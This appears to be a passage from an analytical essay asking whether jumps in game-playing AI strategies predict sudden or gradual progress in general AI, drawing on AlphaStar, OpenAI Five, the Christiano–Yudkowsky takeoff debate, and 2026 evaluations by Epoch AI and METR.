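A real change of strategy is just as large when plotted on a scale that makes it look gradual. The log odds of a rare strategy may rise in a straight line for weeks, but in hide-and-seek, the seekers still find locked ramps in almost every game after the change and in almost none before it. The smoother scale helps with forecasting if someone knows which strategy to count.

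Games also differ from language models in where the all-or-nothing threshold lies. Training a language model to predict text rewards every small improvement, and researchers apply the all-or-nothing test later. AlphaStar's main training reward was all or nothing. In the earlier example of the five-skill air attack, an agent with only four of the skills loses, so training discourages the attack. The threshold therefore affects what the agent learns as well as how the chart looks, and no other choice of chart would remove the plateau.

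*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes the closest parallel to a strategy shift in language models. It found that models hopped between different modes of answering during pre-training, when they learn to predict text. The hopping remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. Scores on ten common datasets stayed stable, so tracking only those scores would have missed it. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly without competition while overall performance stays steady, which makes the evidence from these games less special but more relevant to other kinds of AI.

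### Where general AI differs from a game

Computers can simulate many games quickly. OpenAI Five played about 250 years of Dota 2 a day, so a strategy that needed a million attempts could appear within hours. An AI system that designs drugs or runs a factory has to wait for real-world results, which should spread its discoveries over a longer time. Programming and mathematics are closer to games because a computer can run the code or check the proof, so fast changes in those fields would be less surprising.

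A game also has a clear winner, which gives the learner an unambiguous reward and the researcher a single scale on which to look for jumps. General ability has no such reward or scale. When Christiano proposed comparing the speed of AI research from one year to the next, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Without an agreed scale, people can disagree about whether there was a jump in a given year.

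In self-play, the opponents improve along with the learner, and changes in their play can suddenly change the learner's best response. A model that learns from a fixed collection of text has no such opponent. The theory of competing learners should therefore apply mainly to AI systems that compete, such as those that attack computer networks and those that defend them.

Finally, teams training game-playing AI could start again. OpenAI undid surgeries that failed and later repeated its whole project in two months. Companies that train general AI can also return to an earlier snapshot. Their published curves reflect many human decisions, as OpenAI Five's did. But restoring a snapshot cannot undo the effects of a system already in wide use, so a brief jump that wasted one afternoon in a game project could do far more damage outside it.

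### Recent evidence on the longer timescales

Direct measurements of current AI are better evidence than games of how progress happens from one system to the next and across the field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Christiano estimated that AlphaGo's successor was about ten years ahead of its trend. The Mythos result fits his expectation that jumps become smaller in crowded fields, although seven months is a long time in software security, where defenders need to fix flaws before attackers can use them.

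*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published by the independent evaluator METR in November 2026, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought this was probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The estimate describes faster progress rather than a sudden jump in capability. Christiano had predicted that AI would speed up AI research gradually before taking it over, and a doubling of the pace looks like an early stage of that. The doubling does not rule out Yudkowsky's threshold, because a system approaching one would also speed up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether the pace rose gradually or all at once. The estimate also covers only tasks with a clear definition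 of success, which are the ones most like games.
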